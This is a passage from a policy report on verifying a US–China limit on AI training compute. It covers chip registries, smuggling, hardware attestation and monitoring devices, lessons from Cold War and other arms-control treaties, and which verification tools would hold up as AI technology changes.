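More immediately, a second supply chain is growing beside the first. Both are concentrated, so inspectors could count new chips in both if the two governments let them in. Barnett expects this to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. But American inspectors would need access to SMIC's and Huawei's factories, and Chinese inspectors would want access to TSMC's in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

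### Old chips and fleet turnover

Suppose every new AI chip carries a verification feature from year 0. The chips already in use do not have it. If the world's installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, an illustrative figure, and nobody scraps old chips, the share without the feature after t years is

1 / 2.5^t.

| Year | Installed computing power | Without the feature | Share without the feature |
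|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| 2 | 625 | 100 | 16% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 100 | 6.4% |

The number of old chips barely shrinks in the two years it takes their share to fall to 16%, because the number falls only as owners scrap them. If owners scrapped 5% a year, 90% would still be in use after two years. The 16% share therefore understates the problem, because a cheater needs a certain quantity of computing power, whatever share of the world's total that is. Barnett makes the same point about untracked chips, arguing that a large enough absolute number could undermine an agreement even if most chips were easy to follow.

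The world's AI chips in late 2025, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, could perform about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP a year at half their rated speed, enough for about 25,000 training runs at the reference deal's threshold.

Efficiency gains also make old chips more useful for training. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the old chips could train nine times as many models of that capability in year 2 as in year 0, even though their share of all computing power would have fallen to about a sixth.

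The longer the feature is delayed, the more chips will be made without it. If the late-2025 stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 245 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's earliest date for a hardware mechanism, and all of it would lack the feature. Another year of delay would raise the total to more than 600 million.

A version of this gap already exists. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reports which chips a data centre has and where they are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that it runs on Nvidia's last three generations of chips, but only the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can confirm their identity cryptographically. Reports from the older generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, depend on software that the data centre's operator could tamper with.

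States could replace old chips, but replacing 15.7 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $470 billion. They could instead move old chips into monitored halls and attach devices to them. Barnett mentions that, as a last resort, states could switch off chips that nobody trusts and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The owners would then lose all income from those chips.

### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

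Chips are hardest to register when their owners have reason to hide them. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A November 2025 case involved shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a news report from May 2026, mentions at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each.

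At $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 H100s. Used at half speed for a year, they could complete five training runs at the reference deal's threshold. Barnett points out that smuggling also removes the financial and shipping records that investigators would normally use to find hardware. China might know where these chips are, but it couldn't declare them without admitting to the smuggling.

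Official records can mislead too. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the US government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had been delivered. Nvidia later shipped small quantities of H200s but has since stopped. An inspector who used export licences to estimate the Chinese stock in May would have overcounted by nearly 880,000 chips.

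A state can also use chips outside its territory. Chinese developers have rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the US Commerce Department moved to close in November 2026. TecnoAndroid notes that knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using its computing power. The reference deal has the same weakness. If a Chinese company trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the run might not appear in any Chinese register, and American companies could do the same elsewhere. The parties could fix this by making each state declare the large clusters its companies use abroad, but inspectors would then need the host country's consent. They would also need the cloud company to identify its customers, which ChinaTalk considers necessary even to enforce current export policy.

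Barnett adds that governments may stockpile chips before a deal to keep some unmonitored capacity afterwards. They may also have chips in military data centres that they refuse to show anyone. Even if a government was complying, a rival could not easily tell a legitimate military secret from a hidden AI project.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with US export rules. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a chip or extract data from it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) connects the dispute to suggestions by American lawmakers that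 Nvidia should track its chips and be able to disable them remotely.

Nvidia had no quick way to prove its denial. To show that a chip has no hidden circuit, it would have had to give Chinese experts its design files and let them compare these with scans of finished chips, and researchers have not yet worked out how to do that reliably. The Chinese government may also have had commercial motives, since it was already encouraging companies to buy domestic chips after the US banned H20 sales earlier that year. Even without those motives, the suspicion would be difficult to remove.

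The fear of remote shutdown has some basis in published proposals. Under the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip would stop working without a valid licence, so whoever issued the licences could disable it. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the inspected state issues its own licences from a few designated chips. Inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips, so they would know about every licence but could not refuse one. This would reduce the risk of a rival switching off a country's data centres, but it would not protect against a hidden circuit that neither side had agreed to.

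The dispute also affects which chips a future agreement would have to cover. Xu argued that Huawei's chips are less powerful than imported ones but have a guaranteed supply. Every Chinese company that switches for this reason starts using chips whose keys, firmware and factories are under Chinese control.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling, mainly to China. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism could be any one of software, hardware or physical checks, including "periodic on-site audits". The department would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement.

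Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, makes the fair criticism that inspections on a predictable schedule give a smuggler time to put the chips back or borrow others for the day. A registry under the reference deal would have the same problem, so it would need random or short-notice visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

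Nvidia has since gone some way towards this. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The chips covered are a small fraction of the world's stock. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites a CSET estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

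The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Leaders have also agreed to attach the Match Act, which would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Together, the two measures are meant to track American chips abroad and slow the Chinese factories that could make replacements.

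The Chip Security Act would give engineers practice in tracking large numbers of chips, and might show which methods fail. It would also help count American chips in third countries, but it would not cover chips inside the United States or Huawei's chips. China would see the Act as a tool for denying it technology, and negotiators who later proposed location checks on both sides would have to overcome that association.

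### Devices that both sides could build

States could avoid much of this distrust by putting the verification hardware in separate devices. Baker and colleagues recommend designs that are simple, open to inspection, identical for all parties and perhaps jointly developed.

1. Engineers from both sides agree on a design for a tap or sensor and publish it.
2. Each side watches the manufacture and assembly of the devices.
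3. The inspected state scans every device before installation and takes a random sample apart.
4. It restricts how much the devices can transmit, so that a hidden function could send little out and receive no commands.
5. Inspectors seal the devices in enclosures that reveal tampering, and return to examine a random sample.

The inspected state needs both the scans and the dismantling. If the 100,000 chips in the reference deal sit eight to a server, with one device on each server, there are 12,500 devices. Dismantling 300 of them would probably reveal a problem that affected one device in a hundred. But a rival intelligence service might need only one altered device, and a sample of 300 would have a 2.4% chance of including it. Scanning every device and limiting what each can send protects against a single altered device.

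| | Features inside the chip | Separate devices |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in use | Mostly excluded | States could add devices later |
| Chips from a rival's factories | Inspectors must trust the rival's keys, firmware and layout | Inspectors need not trust the chip, but must adjust the device to it |
| Precision | Potentially very high | Leaves a margin for hidden work |
| Who controls the design | The chip company | Both states, if they cooperate |
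| Undeclared clusters | A licence requirement could disable new chips | No effect, because nobody has attached a device |

The two approaches can also interfere with each other. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting the links between chips, both to prove how many chips are working together and to protect the model from theft. A tap on an encrypted link would record nothing useful unless the state shared the key.

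Baker and colleagues think separate devices suit the early years of an agreement, when missing a small amount of undeclared computing matters less. As algorithms improve, the same amount would allow more dangerous work. The states could then switch to verification features inside the chips, if they had found a way to trust each other's chips by then.

Researchers also disagree about how much two rivals could build together. Baker and colleagues think rivals could jointly vet chips for analysing the data, though these would be harder to check than simple sensors. Cankaya would have rivals share only simple optical parts.

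However, simple parts limit what the inspectors can see. An optical splitter can copy the traffic on an optical cable between servers, but some of the fastest links connect chips within a server or even within one package. Baker and colleagues expect that tapping those links would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chip, much of which is proprietary. Nvidia and Huawei would both have to agree, and each would have to show its designs to engineers from the other's country.

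## Arms control regimes that weapons technology overtook

Rival states have let each other's inspectors into sensitive places before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile plant around the clock, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Other arms control agreements ran into trouble after they were signed, when the weapons changed and the parties were still counting the old ones.

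### SALT I and multiple warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their nuclear weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed them in May 1972 after three years of negotiation. One agreement restricted defences against missiles, and the other froze the number of launchers, which are the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos and up to 710 submarine tubes, and the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes.

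The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. A silo is large and stays in one place. Satellites could not show how many missiles a factory had made or how many warheads a missile carried.

The SALT I agreement did not restrict missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, or MIRVs, which can each hit several places at once. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the omission partly to timing. The talks opened a year late, in autumn 1969, and during the delay the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

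The United States then put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, adding 1,100 warheads without building any new silos. It also fitted 31 submarines, with 16 tubes each, for Poseidon missiles that carried about ten warheads apiece, or nearly 5,000 in all. The Soviet Union followed, and its 308 largest missiles eventually carried up to ten warheads each. The satellite counts of launchers were accurate, but they no longer measured the destructive power each side feared.

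SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, capped the number of missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Since neither side could see inside the other's missiles, the negotiators agreed that once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. The US Senate never approved the treaty. START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads and let inspectors check them, 19 years after SALT I had left them without a limit.

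SALT I also left out mobile missiles. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) reports that the Soviet Union saw no reason to freeze a weapon that neither side had, while the United States wanted a ban because mobile missiles would be hard to verify. The United States could only declare that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union deployed a mobile long-range missile in 1985.

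The negotiators knew the freeze was a stopgap. It was due to last five years, and the State Department (1972) called it "limited in scope and time" in the letter that sent it to the president.

### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bans most countries from having nuclear weapons but lets them run reactors and fuel plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For two decades, its inspectors mainly audited the material that countries declared, by comparing records with measurements, sealing containers and installing cameras.

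Iraq evaded nuclear safeguards by leaving parts of its programme out of its declarations. Inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared fuel in order, while scientists worked on a weapons programme in other buildings at the same site. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium by an electromagnetic method that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq had also hidden the extent of the programme from American intelligence and had come very close to a weapon. The safeguards failed to detect the programme, as a chip registry would fail to detect a computing cluster that a state did not declare.

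The IAEA's member states took six years to agree on a remedy. Under the model Additional Protocol of 1997, a state declares much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol applies only to states that accept it, and about 140 have. Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 but stopped in 2021, as American sanctions increased and its enrichment programme grew. The IAEA got better tools fairly quickly, but a state that worries its neighbours can still refuse them.

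### The Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, combines a broad ban with specific lists. The ban covers any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps for a purpose the convention does not permit, even a chemical nobody had thought of in 1993. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Three lists, known as schedules, name particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must monitor.

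Soviet chemists had developed a family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, that were not on the lists. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, helped expose it in the Russian press in 1992. But in 2013 the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) still said they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichok agents to its schedules of controlled chemicals. This was the first change to the schedules since the convention came into force, and it took effect in June 2020. Members agreed to it 27 years after the first public reports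 of Novichoks but only 21 months after the attack.

Two months after the new lists took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW identified a Novichok-type nerve agent that the new lists did not include. Using it as a weapon was still illegal because the general-purpose criterion covered it. The broad ban had therefore covered new agents twice, but inspectors had no routine way to look for unlisted ones.

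### Two clauses for future weapons

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other half of SALT I, limited interceptor missiles, their launchers and their radars. Its negotiators also tried to provide for future inventions. Under Agreed Statement D, an attachment to the treaty, if defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, appeared, the parties would discuss specific limits on them and could amend the treaty.

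The clause caused a dispute when President Reagan began a programme to develop missile defences in space. In 1985, his administration argued that Agreed Statement D allowed the United States to develop and test the new systems and restricted only their deployment. Many senators and several of the treaty's negotiators replied that the treaty banned testing space-based defences of any kind. Congress refused to fund tests that violated this stricter reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

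The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 because its government wanted to defend the whole country against a small number of missiles from states such as North Korea. It planned to use ground-launched interceptor missiles, which the treaty already covered, rather than lasers. The treaty's clause on new technology did not address a change in one party's goals.

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. Under Article V, a party that believed a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging could raise it in a joint commission, but the other party did not have to accept a limit.

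President Putin announced several such weapons in 2018. Avangard, a gliding warhead, flies on a type of missile the treaty already counted, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. A nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile did not fit any of the treaty's categories, and Russia said its limits did not apply to them. When the treaty ended, the clause had still not brought either weapon under a limit.

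CSBA, a US defence think tank, notes in *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* that some experts wanted the United States to offer only a short extension of the treaty in 2021, on condition that Russia negotiate about these weapons and others outside the treaty. The Biden administration instead agreed to five years without conditions. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. Three other agreements, including the INF Treaty, had already been abandoned, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

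New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, but the two governments did not formally agree to this, and President Trump called for a new treaty instead. Both sides lost the inspections and data exchanges that had shown them each other's forces, although they could still observe each other by satellite.

### The test ban

Scientists began working on ways to verify a ban on nuclear tests decades before states agreed to one. Underground explosions and earthquakes both send waves through the earth, and in the late 1950s seismologists often could not tell them apart.

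This uncertainty affected the 1963 negotiations, according to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, because inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The article attributes both numbers to political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, rather than to seismology. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures. That year they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they continued testing underground.

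The research continued although there was no treaty to verify. In 1959, the United States had started Project Vela, which paid for seismological research and a network of about 120 standard stations worldwide. Scientists in many countries used the records, which also helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. The group designed a global monitoring system and tested it in three large trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995.

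The superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Many seismologists thought the accusation came from a faulty conversion from seismic waves to explosive yield. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion looked larger. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Inspectors who had to convert Huawei chips into H100-equivalents would face a similar problem.

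Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after less than three years of formal talks. They could adopt a monitoring system that already existed in outline. The treaty provides for 321 stations, and in 2006 the still incomplete network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

Early research shortened the technical work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the timing of the agreement also owed much to the end of the Cold War. The treaty has still never come into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

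| Regime | What the parties counted or checked | What changed | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Launchers | Missiles carried several warheads | START I limited warheads | 19 years after SALT I |
| IAEA safeguards | Declared nuclear material | Iraq hid a weapons programme | Additional Protocol | 6 years after the discovery |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Listed chemicals | Novichok agents were not on the lists | Members added them | 27 years after the first reports, 21 months after the Salisbury attack |
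| ABM Treaty | Interceptors, launchers and radars | Plans for space-based defences, then for national defence | Dispute, then US withdrawal | No agreed solution in 30 years |
| New START | Deployed missiles, bombers and warheads | Russia developed weapons of new kinds | Right to raise the matter | No agreed limit before expiry |
| Test ban | Explosions | Testing moved underground | Research, then a complete ban | 33 years after the partial ban |

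### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating only partly explains why states so rarely agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but states refuse because inspectors who can detect cheating can usually see other things too, such as where a state's defences are weak.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value of the deal to both sides beyond what they would have without it, G is what the cheater gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. If later periods count as much as the present one, the deal can deter cheating when

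[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The left side is the reward that the cheater can expect to lose. The right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, in invented units. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must expose at least 22% of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance doubles to 20%, it must expose at least 63%. Monitoring therefore has to be better when a state can turn a violation into a usable weapon faster.

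Monitoring can also reveal too much, in which case the state doing the watching may prefer to exploit what it learns in a war or an arms race. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is enough to deter cheating and still safe for the inspected state to allow. States can avoid this problem if satellites and spies already provide enough monitoring, as they did in SALT I. A 1964 attempt to freeze missile numbers failed because it needed inspections, which Moscow rejected and American officials privately did not want on their own territory either.

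The INF Treaty shows how a narrower inspection method can help. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which came from the same factory and had an identical first stage. In 1983, Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, had begun developing ways to monitor a factory's exits. In the final system, an X-ray device at the gate measured the second stage inside its canister, enough to tell the missiles apart without revealing the SS-25's design.

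The political change mattered as much as the device. Soviet leaders under Mikhail Gorbachev decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval can make rivals more willing to sign agreements, sometimes with intensive verification.

After 1991, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt, a mistake that contributed to the invasion of 2003. If a government closed a military data centre to inspectors,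 they would similarly be unsure whether it was hiding a violation or protecting other secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. However, they chose the cases themselves, and governments' reasons are often hard to establish from archives, especially Soviet ones.

### Telling military from civilian uses

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of weapon technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets an inspector might see. Some technologies changed over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

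| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970; the first satellites. Few obstacles to agreement (2 episodes) | Warships, aircraft, artillery. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (16 episodes) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material, chemical weapons. Agreements need narrow rules or intrusive inspections (6 episodes) | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements, and none with adequate verification (5 episodes) |

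The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction for years. Governments failed to limit air forces in the same period. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and the British feared that inspections would reveal how few arms they had.

A technology can also move from one group to another. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites. Within a decade, the missiles had moved into silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch pads. Satellites went the other way, because by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

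Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. This disagreement matters for AI because researchers can improve verification tools but cannot ensure that training will keep looking different from inference.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone", where agreements nearly always fail. Military and civilian AI look alike, the evidence that distinguishes them is in the code, and both armies and companies will use AI everywhere. They suggest that states might do better to agree on how to use such technologies than to limit who has them, although states would then discover violations only after the damage was done.

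That verdict is mostly about finished AI systems and their military uses. The reference deal counts chips and training runs, which War on the Rocks places between missile silos and biotechnology. A training cluster is easier to find than a fermenter. But one cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector who measures its workload may learn a lot about all of them. So chips are probably easier to count than most technologies in the dead zone, but not much easier to inspect.

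### Which regimes adapted

Nuclear safeguards adapted best, and Vaynman and Volpe's account helps to explain why. Nuclear plants are isolated from most other military and commercial activity, so wider access to them reveals little else. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. The scandal over Iraq's secret nuclear program had also given governments a reason to act, and the states worst placed to accept the new protocol could stay out without blocking it for others.

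The chemical convention also adapted, but more slowly. Its members could change its lists of chemicals without renegotiating the treaty, but the chemical industry reaches across the whole economy, and companies had pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. The Novichoks came from Russia, which had inherited the Soviet programme, and Russia supported an addition to the lists only after the Salisbury attack had made them notorious.

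SALT I could not adapt until the superpowers allowed inspectors near their missiles, because counting warheads requires much closer access than counting silos. For most of the Cold War, they considered that access too intrusive. The ABM Treaty and New START failed for a different reason. Each side could see roughly what the other was building, but the treaties required only a discussion of new weapons, and the side with the new weapon had no reason to give it up. The five cases suggest, but cannot prove, that a procedure for updating an agreement works badly if the party that benefits from the gap can veto the update.

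### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pace is the most obvious difference. Nuclear inspectors have used the same benchmark for about half a century: eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. Critics think the figure is too high, but the physics does not change. On the low estimate, the compute needed to train an AI model to a given capability falls threefold a year. If the plutonium requirement had fallen that fast, eight kilograms would have become 33 grams in five years.

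The arms control responses look even slower when compared with gains in AI efficiency. The quickest, the listing of Novichoks after Salisbury, took 21 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about sevenfold if efficiency tripled each year, and 23-fold if it rose sixfold. Over the six years that the Additional Protocol took, it would fall 729-fold even at the lower rate. AI developers may achieve every year a gain as large as the one-time increase from one warhead to three on the Minuteman III.

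AI can also advance without outside observers noticing. MIRVs needed flight tests, which ships and radar stations could follow, and the SALT II rule about tested types depended on this. Underground explosions shake the ground, and nerve agents leave traces in their victims. By contrast, a better training method is an idea and some code, and researchers may find it with a handful of chips. If AI systems speed up this research, a hidden project could reach a dangerous capability sooner, which is equivalent to raising λ in Coe and Vaynman's model. Inspectors would then need better monitoring even though they had less to observe.

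War on the Rocks adds that AI changes the trade-off between transparency and security. The X-ray device in the INF Treaty measured the dimensions of a missile stage and little else. A stream of signed reports about chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its hardware is, especially if a rival's AI combines the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. A state would also have to consider what better AI systems might later learn from the data it hands over now. The article's proposed test is whether the inspected side can confirm that the evidence of compliance is separate from its secrets. Nobody has shown that this is possible for AI clusters against a hostile state.

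The incentives may also differ. By 1972, each superpower could destroy the other whatever the other did, so a small lead in missiles gave little advantage. If a lead in AI could turn into lasting dominance, the leading state would lose by warning its rival. War on the Rocks therefore describes an exchange of warnings as plausible only if neither side expects a lead to last, and as a weaker bargain than a cap.

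The parties are also different. Washington and Moscow made the bilateral treaties among these cases over decades, as they learned each other's methods. China took part in none of those treaties, but its officials know international inspections because it belongs to the nuclear and chemical treaties and has signed the test ban. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers, look for lessons in past cooperation and propose turning broad aims for AI into specific claims that the two countries could check. Their governments' AI dialogue has not yet done this.

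Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, though they assume several of these difficulties, including that training spreads over many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that military and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. They still conclude that states could verify rules about computing in data centres after a few years of serious effort, and they cite the new methods that made the INF Treaty possible. Their conclusion is about whether states could check a rule, which the United States could also do when its satellites counted Soviet silos.

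## Which tools survive which changes, and how to design for change

The parties to an AI agreement would want verification tools that, unlike the silo counts, stay useful after the technology changes and the rules have to change with it.

In the table below, a tool "holds" against a change if inspectors could still rely on it after the parties rewrote their rules to fit. A "weakened" tool would leave a much larger gap or need a redesign, and a tool that "fails" could no longer do its job in the reference deal. A tool can hold without being strong, as long as the change would not make it much worse. The last row covers programmable guarantees, updatable rules that run on hardware attached to each chip. These exist only as designs and early prototypes, so their ratings apply only if engineers can make the guarantees work.

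| Tool | Efficiency gains | Inference scaling | Distributed training | Automated research | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and location checks | Weakened | Holds | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Attestation in chips | Holds | Holds | Weakened | Weakened | Fails |
| Taps with recomputation | Holds | Holds | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Power and other sensors | Fails | Weakened | Weakened | Fails | Weakened |
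| Whistleblowers and interviews | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weakened | Holds |
| National technical means | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Holds |
| Programmable guarantees | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weakened | Weakened |

### The disputed marks

As efficiency gains lower the threshold, sensors and taps both have to find smaller violations, but the change affects them very differently. On the reference deal's 100,000 chips, the most favourable test of power readings left room for about 18 hidden runs of 10^25 FLOP a year, or 180 runs of 10^24. With taps and recomputation, inspectors can respond to a tenfold lower threshold by drawing ten times as many samples.

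Automated research makes the chip registry more important, because governments would have little besides chips to watch. It also makes the registry less sufficient, because much research can run on a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find all clusters that small.

Whistleblowers and interviews are marked "weakened" under automated research because declared companies would still have staff whom inspectors could question. The mark could arguably be "fails". Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research illegal, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, partly because most people and companies obey the law. But a government with capable AI agents would need only a few people willing to break an agreement.

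Attestation fails on new chips because American inspectors would have to rely on keys issued by Huawei. It would rate better if Huawei allowed joint oversight of its keys and firmware.

National technical means combine satellites with intelligence gathering, and distributed training affects the two differently. Satellites would almost certainly miss a cluster of 16 chips, but an informant or an intercepted message could reveal a site of any size. Evidence is thin even for large sites. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, only one analysis of public information supports the claim that investigators can detect a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and researchers have done little work on active concealment. If training efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years.

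No tool survives the shift to automated research. A tap can help show that an AI agent wrote and ran a program, but nobody has written a rule that settles whether the program was forbidden research.

### Tools tied to one claim and general tools

Amodo points out that some verification tools work for several rules while others suit only one. For example, a device that counts operations to check the claim "no run above 10^25 FLOP" serves a single claim. A general tool produces evidence for a statement such as "this chip ran this code on this data", which inspectors can use to answer many questions.

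| Claim to check | Operation counter | Record of code and data |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| These chips did only inference | No | Yes |
| The model in use passed the agreed tests | No | Yes, if the record includes a hash of the weights |
| Each answer used less than a set amount of inference | No | Yes |
| Training used only permitted methods | No | Yes, if the parties can agree on what counts as a new method |

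Early research mostly started from particular violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs above a FLOP threshold. Scher and Thiergart also used a threshold on pre-training compute, but described it as a stand-in. They thought an ideal agreement might approve AI development only on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but set that idea aside because AI safety was too poorly understood.

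General tools stay useful longer because the parties can ask a new question without installing new equipment. Cankaya's tap-based design separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, so the programs that examine the evidence could change while the taps and hashes stayed the same. The parties can use the record to identify each forward pass and tell which hardware performed it and when.

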